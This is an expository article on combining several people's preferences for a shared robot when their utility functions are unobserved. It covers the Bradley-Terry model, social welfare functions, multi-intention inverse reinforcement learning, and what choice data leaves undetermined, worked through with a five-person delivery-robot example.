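# Combining people's preferences in robot learning when their utility functions are unknown

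## One robot, many people, and utilities nobody can see

Preference aggregation in robot learning is the problem of turning what several people do and choose into behaviour for a robot they share. It arises wherever those people want different things from the robot, such as an assistive robot in a care home or a delivery robot in an office block. Work on the problem draws on robot learning, which has methods for inferring one person's wishes from their behaviour, and on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the latter field to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France.

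Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed the methods for fitting a robot to its user and found that most of them model a single person. Their own case is an assistive robot that carries out a frailty assessment while the caregiver and the care recipient disagree about how it should go. Even if the robot has learned what each of them wants, no behaviour will suit both perfectly, and someone has to decide how far each person gets their way. That decision seems to call for each person's *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is for that person, but nobody observes those numbers directly.

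### A delivery robot as a decision process

Researchers in robot learning would model a robot that carries parcels through a building as a *Markov decision process*. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains this model using a robot that reaches for an object on a desk. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and which doors are open. An *action* is a control input, such as turning left or waiting. A *transition distribution* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The next state can be uncertain because, for example, someone may step out of the lift. The process is "Markov" because, once the present state and action are known, the robot's earlier path doesn't improve the prediction of the next state. An *initial-state distribution* gives the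 probability of each starting state, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps a delivery lasts.

The remaining part is the *reward function* $r(s,a)$, a number for each state $s$ and action $a$. A whole delivery is a *trajectory* $\xi$, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its reward is usually the sum along the way:

$$R(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t).$$

In robot learning, a utility function takes the form of a reward function. One person's $r$ might be negative whenever the robot rattles past their desk, and their $R(\xi)$ measures how good or bad the whole delivery was for them.

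Engineers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features they can measure, such as travel time, noise and distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) writes the reward of a state as $w^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ lists their weights. The reward of a trajectory is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features over all its states. The robot can compute $\phi(\xi)$ for any trajectory, but the person's true $w$ is unknown.

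A *policy* is a rule that specifies the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected cumulative reward. This requires a reward function, but five people in a building may each have a different one.

### Five people and three routes

Five people share the delivery robot, which can take route A, B or C. The three people in group X have the same utilities as one another, and the two in group Y have the same utilities as each other.

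| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three people in group X | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Each of the two people in group Y | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Each entry is the cumulative reward that one person gets when the robot takes that route, and all five people's rewards are, by assumption, on a common scale. Group X ranks the routes A, B, C, and Group Y ranks them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the groups disagree only about where A ranks.

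The robot never receives this table. It records only people's choices, namely the routes they steer it along and the route they pick when it offers them two. The table lets the reader judge the methods in a way nobody in a real building could. Experimenters also judge methods against preferences they already know. *LEMUR* (2026) tests a method for learning from several teachers at once, using two simulated teachers who put conflicting weights on two objectives. In the mildest conflict, one teacher's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the other's are 0.4 and 0.6. In the strongest, they are 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.1 and 0.9. Because the experimenters set the weights, they could compare what the method learned with a policy trained on the true rewards.

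### Demonstrations, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person, the *demonstrator*, produces to show the robot how to do the task, for instance by steering it remotely down the corridor. Inferring a reward function from such behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). A *comparison* is a person's report of which of two robot trajectories they prefer. Bıyık argues for comparisons because demonstrations often misrepresent what people want. Steering a robot with many joints is hard, and he cites work on driving which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. But a comparison carries little information, while a demonstration gives an action for every state along the way. Some robots learn from feedback that is even easier for people to give. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee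 and colleagues, 2026) uses short stretches of robot movement that each user has labelled good or bad.

People slip. Someone in group X, for whom A is better than B by 0.3, will now and then pick B. The usual description of such slips is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that person $i$ chooses option $a$ over option $b$ is a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P_i(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i\,(u_i(a)-u_i(b))}}.$$

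Here $u_i$ is the person's utility function and $\beta_i$ is their *choice consistency*, which measures how reliably their choices follow their utilities. At $\beta=0$ the person picks each option with equal probability. Someone in group X, for whom the utility gap between A and B is 0.3, picks A about 57% of the time at $\beta=1$, 82% at $\beta=5$ and 99.8% at $\beta=20$. A larger gap has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. At $\beta=5$ the same person picks A over C, a gap of 1.0, about 99% of the time.

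Bıyık uses a similar model for demonstrations, in which the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory $\xi$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$, so better trajectories are more likely but poor ones remain possible. He gives demonstrations and comparisons separate values of $\beta$, which makes sense if a person can be clumsy with a joystick and still choose carefully between two videos.

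This model is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual version assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, point to evidence that people give rare bad events more weight than that, which matters for a robot that might very occasionally bump into someone. In their preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, where risk-sensitive users generated the preferences, a learner that accounted for this extra weight recovered much better reward functions than one that did not. The three routes in the example carry no such risk, so the usual model is adequate for them.

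### Why choices do not show whose gain is larger

*Ordinal information* covers only which option a person prefers, while *cardinal information* also covers by how much. If the people in group X always chose the option they preferred, the robot would learn only that they rank A over B over C. The utilities 1, 0.7, 0 and 1, 0.01, 0 would fit their choices equally well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) works through such a case, in which the utility curve that a robot learns from choices differs from the hidden one although both produce the same preferences.

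People's mistakes seem to offer a way to measure how strongly they prefer one option to another. If people err more often when the gap in utility is small, the frequency of errors measures the gap, and the Bradley-Terry model turns ordinal answers into cardinal estimates. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that these estimates mean much. They write about language models and a single developer's preferences, but the formula is the same. Nearly everyone will choose a corrected text over one with an obvious spelling mistake, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both preferences are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain each pair only once, which leaves no frequency to measure. Building the reward from shared features reduces this second problem, because different pairs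 then help estimate the same few weights, but the estimate is only as good as the choice of features.

Even with unlimited comparisons from every person, and people who follow the formula exactly, the robot could not tell whether group X gains more from route A than group Y loses. In the formula, $\beta$ and the utility difference appear only as a product, so doubling every utility in group Y and halving the group's $\beta$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But it can change which route is best by total utility. With the utilities in the table, the five people together get 3.0 from route A and 2.7 from route B, so A has the higher total. With group Y's utilities doubled, they get 3.0 from A and 3.3 from B, so B does.

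Assuming that $\beta$ is the same for everybody puts the estimates on a single scale. But a careless person then appears to care little about which route the robot takes, and a decisive person appears to care a lot. Nothing in the choices supports this interpretation over the alternatives.

People's choices don't determine the zero point of their utilities either. Adding 0.8 to each of group Y's utilities leaves the differences between routes unchanged, so their choices stay the same. The ranking by total utility also stays the same, because every route's total rises by 1.6. But the ranking by the worst-off person's utility changes. In the table, the lowest utility is 0 on route A and 0.3 on route B, which favours B. After the shift, it is 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, which favours A.

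An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person gains more from an option than another loses, or that one person is better off than another. Cardinal information about each person separately is not enough to make one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's scheme, each person's numbers can be stretched and shifted independently without losing information. Neither the sum nor the minimum then gives a stable answer, because the sum requires gains and losses on a common scale and the minimum requires comparable levels. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further and held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that much depends on the purpose. Rankings may be all that a vote can use, but a planner who wants to know which option is better for a population may be justified in using more information. The owner of a delivery robot could treat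 its task as a vote or as a planner's decision, and the two views lead to different methods.

### The task and the decisions it requires

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give the problem a compact form. They start from a Markov decision process with the reward function removed. There are $N$ demonstrators. Each has a private reward function $R_i$ and gives the robot one trajectory. The robot observes all these trajectories and produces one of its own, and its goal is

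$$\tau_R^*\in\arg\max_{\tau}\; W\big(R_1(\tau),\dots,R_N(\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ ranges over the trajectories available. $W$ is a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one score. The two examples they offer are the sum and the minimum, and they go on to work with the sum, the form for which John Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known defence. In the building, the sum selects route A, with 3.0 against 2.7 for B and 0.4 for C. The minimum selects B. The rewards inside $W$ are the true, private ones, so the formula defines success without giving the robot any means of computing it.

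A slightly earlier paper under the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), describes a procedure that runs IRL on each person's demonstrations, combines the estimated rewards with $W$, and optimises the robot's policy for the result. This procedure combines the rewards state by state, while the formula above applies $W$ to whole trajectories. The two methods agree when $W$ is a sum but can differ when it is a minimum. Suppose that a route has two stretches, that one person gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second, and that another gets 0 and then 1. Both finish with 1, so the minimum over the whole route is 1, but taking the minimum on each stretch and then adding gives 0. In a simplified case, the earlier paper also assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total, an assumption that fixes the common scale.

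The formula yields a single course of action for everybody. Kim and colleagues generalise this by letting the robot's maker train $K$ policies for $N$ users, with $K$ no larger than $N$, and choose both the policies and the assignment of users to them to maximise social welfare. The options range from one shared policy ($K = 1$) to one policy per person ($K = N$).

The robot's owner faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The owner first has to find out whether the five people differ in their goals at all, because a clumsy demonstrator and a dissenting one can leave similar records. If the goals do differ, the owner has to infer a reward function for each person or group and work out how much of it their behaviour leaves undetermined. The owner must then either adopt an assumption that puts the rewards on one scale, or give up comparison between people and work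 from rankings, where Arrow's impossibility theorem restricts what any voting rule can achieve. Only then does the owner have a basis for choosing the rule for combining preferences, whether a welfare function or a vote. An engineer who skips these steps and fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons still adopts a rule, because, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves, the fitting implicitly aggregates the people behind the data. After choosing a rule, the owner decides how many policies to train. Demonstrators who understand the rule may exaggerate to pull the robot their way, and a rule that rewards exaggeration may have to be replaced. Finally, someone has to check, without the table of utilities, whether the finished robot serves the five people well.

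## Finding out whether people disagree about goals or only differ in skill and style

Suppose four of the five people in the building steer the delivery robot along route A and the fifth steers it along route B. The log looks the same whether the fifth person wanted something different from the others, pressed the wrong button by mistake, couldn't manage the turn into route A, or wanted the same quick, quiet delivery as everyone else but had their own way of achieving it.

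The owner should treat these cases differently. Averaging reduces the effect of slips. At $\beta=5$, taking the majority of three answers from someone in group X raises the chance of getting A over B from 82% to 91%. Poor drivers keep making mistakes, often the same ones, so the owner should give their runs less weight. Differences in style require neither averaging nor reweighting, because the robot can learn the shared goal from everyone and then use one style or match each person's. Only a difference in goals forces the owner to decide who gets less than they want, so only this case needs a rule for combining preferences.

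Mixing up the cases causes problems in both directions. If everyone has $\beta=5$ and the owner averages all five people's answers as though their differences were mistakes, A beats B 56% to 44%. For a single kind of person with that $\beta$, this would mean a utility gap of 0.05, or near indifference, but each person actually has a gap of 0.3 in one direction or the other. If the owner instead mistakes a clumsy driver for someone with different goals, that driver's errors will influence where the robot goes.

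### One true reward and many noisy observers

The simplest models assume that everybody wants the same thing. In *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), every pair of objects has a true answer, and annotator $k$ reverses it with probability $r_k$. Neither the true answers nor the error rates are known, so the method estimates both with *expectation-maximisation* (EM). It estimates the true answers using the current error rates, then re-estimates each error rate from how often that annotator disagrees with those answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

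The owner can use error rates like these to decide how much each answer should count. If people err independently, the best weight for an annotator with error rate $r_k$ is $\log\frac{1-r_k}{r_k}$, so an annotator who is right 82% of the time should get about five times the weight of one who is right 57% of the time.

The method runs into trouble when an annotator disagrees with the ranking it treats as true. Suppose it settles on A, B, C, from best to worst. Group Y agrees that B ranks above C but disagrees about the other two pairs. With $\beta=5$ and equal numbers of questions on each pair, group Y would contradict this ranking in about 64% of its answers. Its members would then get negative weights, and the method would count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

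Noothigattu and co-authors made a related assumption about demonstrations. As Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each expert's reward function is a random variation on one shared reward function. With rewards that are weighted sums of features, one can write this as

$$w_i = w^* + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $w^*$ holds the shared weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is person $i$'s deviation. If the deviations are independent and average zero, the mean of $n$ people's weights approaches $w^*$, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. People's rewards really do differ in this model, but the differences have no standing of their own, because the robot's target is $w^*$.

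That model is sensible for colleagues who want roughly the same thing, but it fits the building badly. The five people's average utilities are 0.6 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.08 for C, so the "shared reward" favours A. But the individual utilities for A are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and none is close to 0.6. The model predicts utilities scattered around the mean, and these form two clusters. An owner with a separate estimate for each person could notice this, though computing the average requires a common utility scale, which the people's choices don't provide.

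### Separating a shared goal from a personal style

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, kept the shared goal but gave the differences a place of their own. They wrote the reward behind strategy $i$ as

$$R_i = R_0+\alpha_i \tilde R_i.$$

Here $R_0$ is the task reward that everyone shares, $\tilde R_i$ is a reward for the strategy alone, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much the strategy counts. All tennis players want to win the point, for example, but some prefer to do it from the net. The method assumes that demonstrators put the task first, so that every demonstration is close to the best possible on $R_0$. It also needs each demonstration to be labeled with its strategy.

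Training goes through the strategies one at a time, over and over:

1. The current policy for the strategy produces some sample trajectories.
2. A training step adjusts $R_0$ and $\tilde R_i$ so that the human demonstrations score higher than the samples. A penalty on the size of $\tilde R_i$ pushes whatever the strategies have in common into $R_0$.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the combined reward $R_i$.

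Chen and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, with 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum on a cart and two (hopping and crawling) for moving a one-legged robot forward. The learned task reward had a correlation with the true one of 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the one-legged robot. Adversarial IRL, a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations, reached 0.51 and 0.89. For the pendulum's strategy rewards, the average correlation was 0.779, compared with 0.635 when adversarial IRL learned each strategy separately. This difference was barely significant in a one-sided test ($p=0.043$).

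These results are weaker evidence about people than they appear, because the simulated demonstrators were policies that Chen and colleagues had trained on a task reward plus a reward for behaving differently from one another. The method's model assumes the same additive form, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover this structure where it exists.

In a test with people, ten students guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each strategy, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with its best stroke, topspin, it returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 on real returns and 1.284 on copies that the researchers had edited so that the return failed. But the researchers had told the students which stroke to play, and all the students shared the goal of getting the ball back over the net.

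In the delivery building, nobody has established that there is a shared goal. The method would still produce an $R_0$, and it could count some of group Y's objection to route A as "style". One check is to score everyone's demonstrations on the learned $R_0$. If everyone shares the goal, all the demonstrations should score near the top. A group whose careful, repeated runs score badly probably wants something else.

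Researchers first dropped the need for labels. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) takes demonstrations one at a time and first tries to reproduce each by blending policies the robot already has. If the best blend is close enough, the method keeps it. Otherwise it trains a new strategy on the demonstration and keeps whichever of the two matches the demonstration more closely. In a run with 100 demonstrations, it needed only seven strategies.

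The new method's average return was −38.5 on the pendulum, against −166.4 for the 2020 method, and −2,405.5 on a simulated lunar lander, against −9,895.3. But on the lander, the learned task reward had a correlation of only 0.614 with the true one, and the new method did slightly worse than the 2020 method by one measure of distance from the demonstrations (79.9 against 70.9, where lower is better).

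### Sorting demonstrations into an unknown number of goals

*Multi-intention IRL* assumes that each demonstration comes from one of several reward functions, rather than from a single shared goal, and tries to infer which one. Babes and colleagues did this with EM, but the user had to specify the number of reward functions in advance. Choi and Kim removed that requirement for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and Bighashdel and colleagues extended the approach to neural-network rewards.

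Their method revisits the demonstrations in turn. When it reaches one of the $M$ demonstrations, the others already belong to $K$ reward functions, with $M_k$ of them assigned to reward $k$. Before looking at the demonstration itself, the method gives these probabilities:

$$P(\text{reward } k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{a new reward})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

A reward function that already has many demonstrations is more likely to be assigned another, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new reward functions appear. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha_i$ of Chen and colleagues. The method multiplies each probability by the chance that someone pursuing that reward would have acted as the demonstrator did, then rescales the results to add up to one. It draws an assignment at random from these probabilities, adds a new reward function if the draw selects one, and deletes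 any that have lost all their demonstrations. Finally, it adjusts the reward functions so that the behaviour they predict visits the same states as the demonstrations, and moves on to the next demonstration.

In the delivery robot example, a single demonstration can leave a person's goals unclear. Suppose three runs along route A are assigned to a reward that matches group X's utilities, and one run along route B is assigned to a reward that matches group Y's. A fifth person then takes route B. With $\alpha=1$, the starting probabilities for this run are 60% for X's reward, 20% for Y's and 20% for a new one. If people choose routes with $\beta=5$, someone with X's reward takes B 18% of the time and someone with Y's takes it 55% of the time, while an untrained reward gives each route a probability of one third. After accounting for the choice of B, the probabilities are 38% for X's reward,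 38% for Y's and 23% for a new one, so the run could be a slip by someone in group X or a considered choice by someone in group Y.

If the same person takes route B three times and the method treats the three runs as one long demonstration, the probability of Y's reward rises to 75% and that of X's falls to 8%. The method can combine the runs this way only if somebody has recorded that they came from one person.

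Bighashdel and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on three simulated benchmarks and reported advantages over both, including a benefit from inferring the number of rewards during training. All three methods require a model of how the robot's actions change the world. Jayanthi and colleagues raise a further objection to splitting the data into groups before running IRL, which is that each reward function is then learned from only some of the demonstrations, so more reward functions fit them equally well. Even with better data, sorting demonstrations into clusters would not show whether two clusters reflect different goals or different ways of reaching the same goal, such as hopping and crawling.

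### Routing comparisons to several reward models

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models in one network to learn from comparisons. Crowdsourced annotators apply different criteria, and one annotator may judge the same pair differently on different days. A single reward model has to average all these judgments. PrefMoE instead has four "experts", each of which scores a trajectory in its own way. A small network called a router weights the experts based on the trajectory, and the reward is the weighted average of their scores. During training, a penalty keeps all four experts in use. Without it, the router relied on a single expert within 1,000 rounds of training.

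The test used labels from 100 annotators for simulated walking and maze tasks and from 10 for robot-arm tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained a policy on each learned reward and compared the scores. PrefMMT is the same network with one expert, RIME-offline is designed to filter out wrong labels, and MR scores each moment of a trajectory separately.

| Average score | MR | RIME-offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
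|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (normalised score) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (normalised score) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (% success) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

With the total number of comparisons fixed, PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT was negligible when the labels came from 10 people and large when they came from 100. This suggests that the extra experts help by handling disagreement among annotators, not just by adding capacity. PrefMoE also coped better with wrong labels, keeping 88% of its score on the walking tasks when the researchers reversed an additional 30% of the labels, while PrefMMT kept 74%. PrefMoE did worse than PrefMMT at opening a door (74.7% against 80.8%), where Yuan and colleagues think annotators largely shared a criterion. They give a similar explanation for the medium-sized maze, where they report that PrefMoE also did worse,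 but their table shows it ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4.

For the owner of a shared robot, PrefMoE's main limitation is that its router's input includes the trajectory but not who is judging it. If someone in group X and someone in group Y compare the same two runs, PrefMoE predicts the same answer from both. Its experts can capture criteria that vary with the kind of movement, such as stability in one run and speed in another, but they cannot represent a disagreement between two people about the same pair. The scores don't test for this either, because they measure success at the benchmark's single task, not how well the policy suits each annotator. PrefMoE is better seen as a way to learn one robust reward from a mixed crowd.

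### Why pairwise answers without names are not enough

No method can recover the groups from anonymous comparisons in general, even with unlimited data. One example has two large populations choosing between the three routes, each split evenly between two rankings.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people rank | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half rank | C, B, A | C, A, B |
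| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A over C | 50% | 50% |
| Choose B over C | 50% | 50% |
| Favourite of the three | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |

The two populations give identical pairwise answers but need different robots, because the compromise that nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second. Asking people for their favourite among all three is enough to tell the populations apart.

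Slips do not change this. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the point for people who follow the Bradley-Terry model, have rewards that are weighted sums of features, and answer one question each. Let half the population have weights $w$ and the other half $-w$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in features between two options. The share who choose the first option is

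$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w^\top\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-w^\top\Delta)=\tfrac12,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, because $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$. The result is 50% for every pair and every $w$, so the answers reveal nothing about what the two halves want. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward either, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows.

The cancellation fails with three options. Suppose half the first population has utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C, the other half has −1, −0.7 and 0, and everyone has $\beta=5$. When asked for their favourite, 41% pick A, 11% pick B and 48% pick C. In the second population, the figures for A and B are swapped. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice per person from three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights,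 given infinitely many people. The conditions are fairly demanding. The options' features must vary freely over a region around zero, people's weights must be independent of the options they see, and very large weights must be sufficiently rare. A building with three fixed routes does not have that variety. A person's favourite route doesn't show how they rank the other two, so the owner should ask for the full ranking.

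Chidambaram and colleagues also ran an experiment with language models and three invented personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user answered one question. For the two opposites, models trained on choices between two options predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, not far above guessing. Training on choices among three options raised both figures to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with plentiful data and the true types reached 71% to 77%, so three options narrowed the gap for the opposite types, but much of it remained.

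Another approach is to ask each person many questions. If the reward has $d$ features, Chidambaram and colleagues show that $d$ sufficiently different pairs of options determine a person's weights, provided one knows how often that person would choose each option. For a delivery robot with features for time, noise and distance from people, three pairs would be enough, each asked several times. For a neural-network reward, the number of pairs needed becomes impractical.

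### What to record when collecting the data

The owner should decide what to store before collecting any data, because no later analysis can restore names that weren't recorded. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of record adds. An anonymous 50–50 split between two routes could come from a building where everyone guesses, one where half the people firmly prefer each route, or one where nobody has a preference but the screen forces them to choose. The owner should average in the first building and look for a compromise or personalise in the second, but the choice hardly matters in the third.

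Repeated answers from the same person separate lasting disagreement from guessing. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different people give different answers to a question, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person gives different answers when asked twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much people's typical answers vary from person to person. In a large population with the building's three-to-two mix and $\beta=5$, two people disagree about A and B 49% of the time, and one person disagrees with themselves 30% of the time. If everyone were the same kind of person and picked A 56% of the time, both figures would be 49%. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent once one knows who is answering, so the owner should leave enough time between them for people to forget what they said.

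A "no preference" button lets people avoid a forced choice. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only the combination of repeated answers and this button reliably showed whether to average, personalise or ask further. The simulations used 512 anonymous answers per question, and at most 64 repeated answers and 64 answers with the button. Their mathematical guarantee would require about 11,000 repeated pairs per question for 95% confidence, with three questions and the same margins as in the simulations. They have tested the approach only on synthetic data.

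Each answer and each run should carry a stable identifier for the person, which can be a code instead of a name. Some questions should come up again weeks later, and some should ask for a ranking of three or more trajectories. These records show whether differences between people last, but a lasting difference can still be one of skill or style. Asking people to compare videos of two routes and to rate a colleague's run helps separate these from differences in goals. Someone who steers along route B but prefers the video of route A probably lacks skill. Someone who is as happy with a colleague's run as with their own has a different style. Someone who steers along B, chooses B on video and still objects to A a month later wants the robot to do something different.

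## Inferring each person's reward, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

With a record of where each person steered the robot and which videos they picked, the owner can try to infer a reward function for each of the five people. The usual method is *maximum-entropy IRL*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from a single choice to a series of choices. Even with unlimited records, many different reward functions would fit each person's behaviour equally well. Most of them would lead a robot with one user to do the same thing, but when several people share the robot, the choice among these functions can determine whose route it takes.

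### Maximum-entropy IRL for one person

Someone steering the robot makes many choices, and each one affects what they can do next. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that person $i$ follows the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_i(s_t,a_t)+\tfrac{1}{\beta_i}H\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $H$ is the *entropy* of the person's choice probabilities, which is zero if they always take the same action in that state and highest if they pick at random. The solution is

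$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a')}},\qquad Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\tfrac{1}{\beta_i}\log\sum_{a}e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as usual from the next state $s'$, and $V_i(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing an action. When there are only two actions and no later steps, this choice model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

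Fitting the model to one person's runs takes four steps:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Work out $Q_i$ and $V_i$ by applying the two right-hand equations repeatedly until the values stop changing.
3. Calculate how probable the model makes the actions in the log.
4. Adjust the reward to make those actions more probable, and go back to step 2.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting ends when the predicted runs have the same averages for time, noise and distance from people as the person's own runs.

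Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists reached the same formulas separately. In the economists' version, people always take the best action, but they know things the observer doesn't, for instance that a colleague is blocking the corridor with a trolley. Both versions give the same choice probabilities, so a low $\beta$ may mean that someone is careless, or that they had good reasons nobody recorded. The approach works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that a model of travellers' route preferences, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved route quality by 16–24%.

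Suppose someone in group X chooses among all three routes in the building with $\beta=5$. They take A 81% of the time, B 18% and C about 0.5%. The logarithm of the ratio between the first two shares is 1.5, which is $\beta$ times the utility gap of 0.3. The same calculation for A and C gives 5.0. However many runs the owner records, the person's route choices determine only these two numbers.

### What a perfect record still leaves open

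Ambiguity in an inferred reward does no harm if it doesn't affect what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the engineer wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. For a robot with one user, $g$ is that user's best policy. For a shared robot, $g$ depends on everyone's rewards, so an ambiguity that is harmless for each person separately can change the result.

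The mildest ambiguities are an added constant and a positive scale factor. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the value of all policies equally if all deliveries take the same number of steps, so the person's best policy stays the same. If route B takes more steps than route A, a bonus for every step favours B. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves that person's best policy unchanged. But both ambiguities matter when several people share the robot, as doubling and shifting group Y's utilities showed earlier.

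*Potential-based shaping* leaves more open, because it allows a different adjustment for every state. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.5 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The robot gains 0.5 on entering the kitchen and loses 0.5 on leaving, so the total for any delivery that starts and ends elsewhere stays the same. But someone reading the learned reward would think the person likes having the robot in the kitchen. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, because with a fixed discount factor such rewards have the same best policies in every environment.

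Shaping one person's reward changes their total by an amount that depends only on where the delivery starts and ends. If all deliveries start and end in the same places, the sum of people's rewards still ranks the routes in the same order. But taking the minimum across people at every step can give a different answer. In the earlier example of a route with two stretches, where one person gets 1 and then 0 and another gets 0 and then 1, the step-by-step minimum adds up to 0. If the first person's $\Phi$ is −1 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends, their rewards become 0 and then 1. Their total and their choices stay the same, but the step-by-step minimum now adds up to 1.

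Behaviour leaves the most undetermined when people only ever do what is best for them. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a robot that has learned the order A, C, B. The robot correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. With several people, the mistake can matter even while A is available, because a compromise is often nobody's first choice and perfect behaviour reveals nothing about second choices. Suppose the robot has given group X the utilities 1, 0 and 0.7 for A, B and C, which fit a person who always takes A just as well as the true 1, 0.7 and 0. The lowest utility among the five people is then 0 on A, 0 on B and 0.2 on C, so an owner who wants to protect the worst-off person picks C, although all five prefer B to C.

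Watching people while they learn to steer doesn't necessarily help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose choices become, on average over time, as good as the best ones available. In general, an observer can infer from this guarantee only the learner's preferred action in each state. Mistakes that follow the softmax formula would reveal more, but careful people make very few. At $\beta=20$, someone in group X takes B about once in 400 runs and C about once in 500 million, so asking them to compare videos of B and C is much quicker.

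For deliveries that all have the same length, start and end, the ambiguities have these effects on the choice of route:

| What stays open for each person | Can change that person's best route | Can change the route with the highest total | Can change the best route for the worst-off person | Can change that person's ranking of routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added constant | No | No | Yes | No |
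| Positive scale factor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Potential-based shaping | No | No | Yes | No |
| Order of the routes never taken | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

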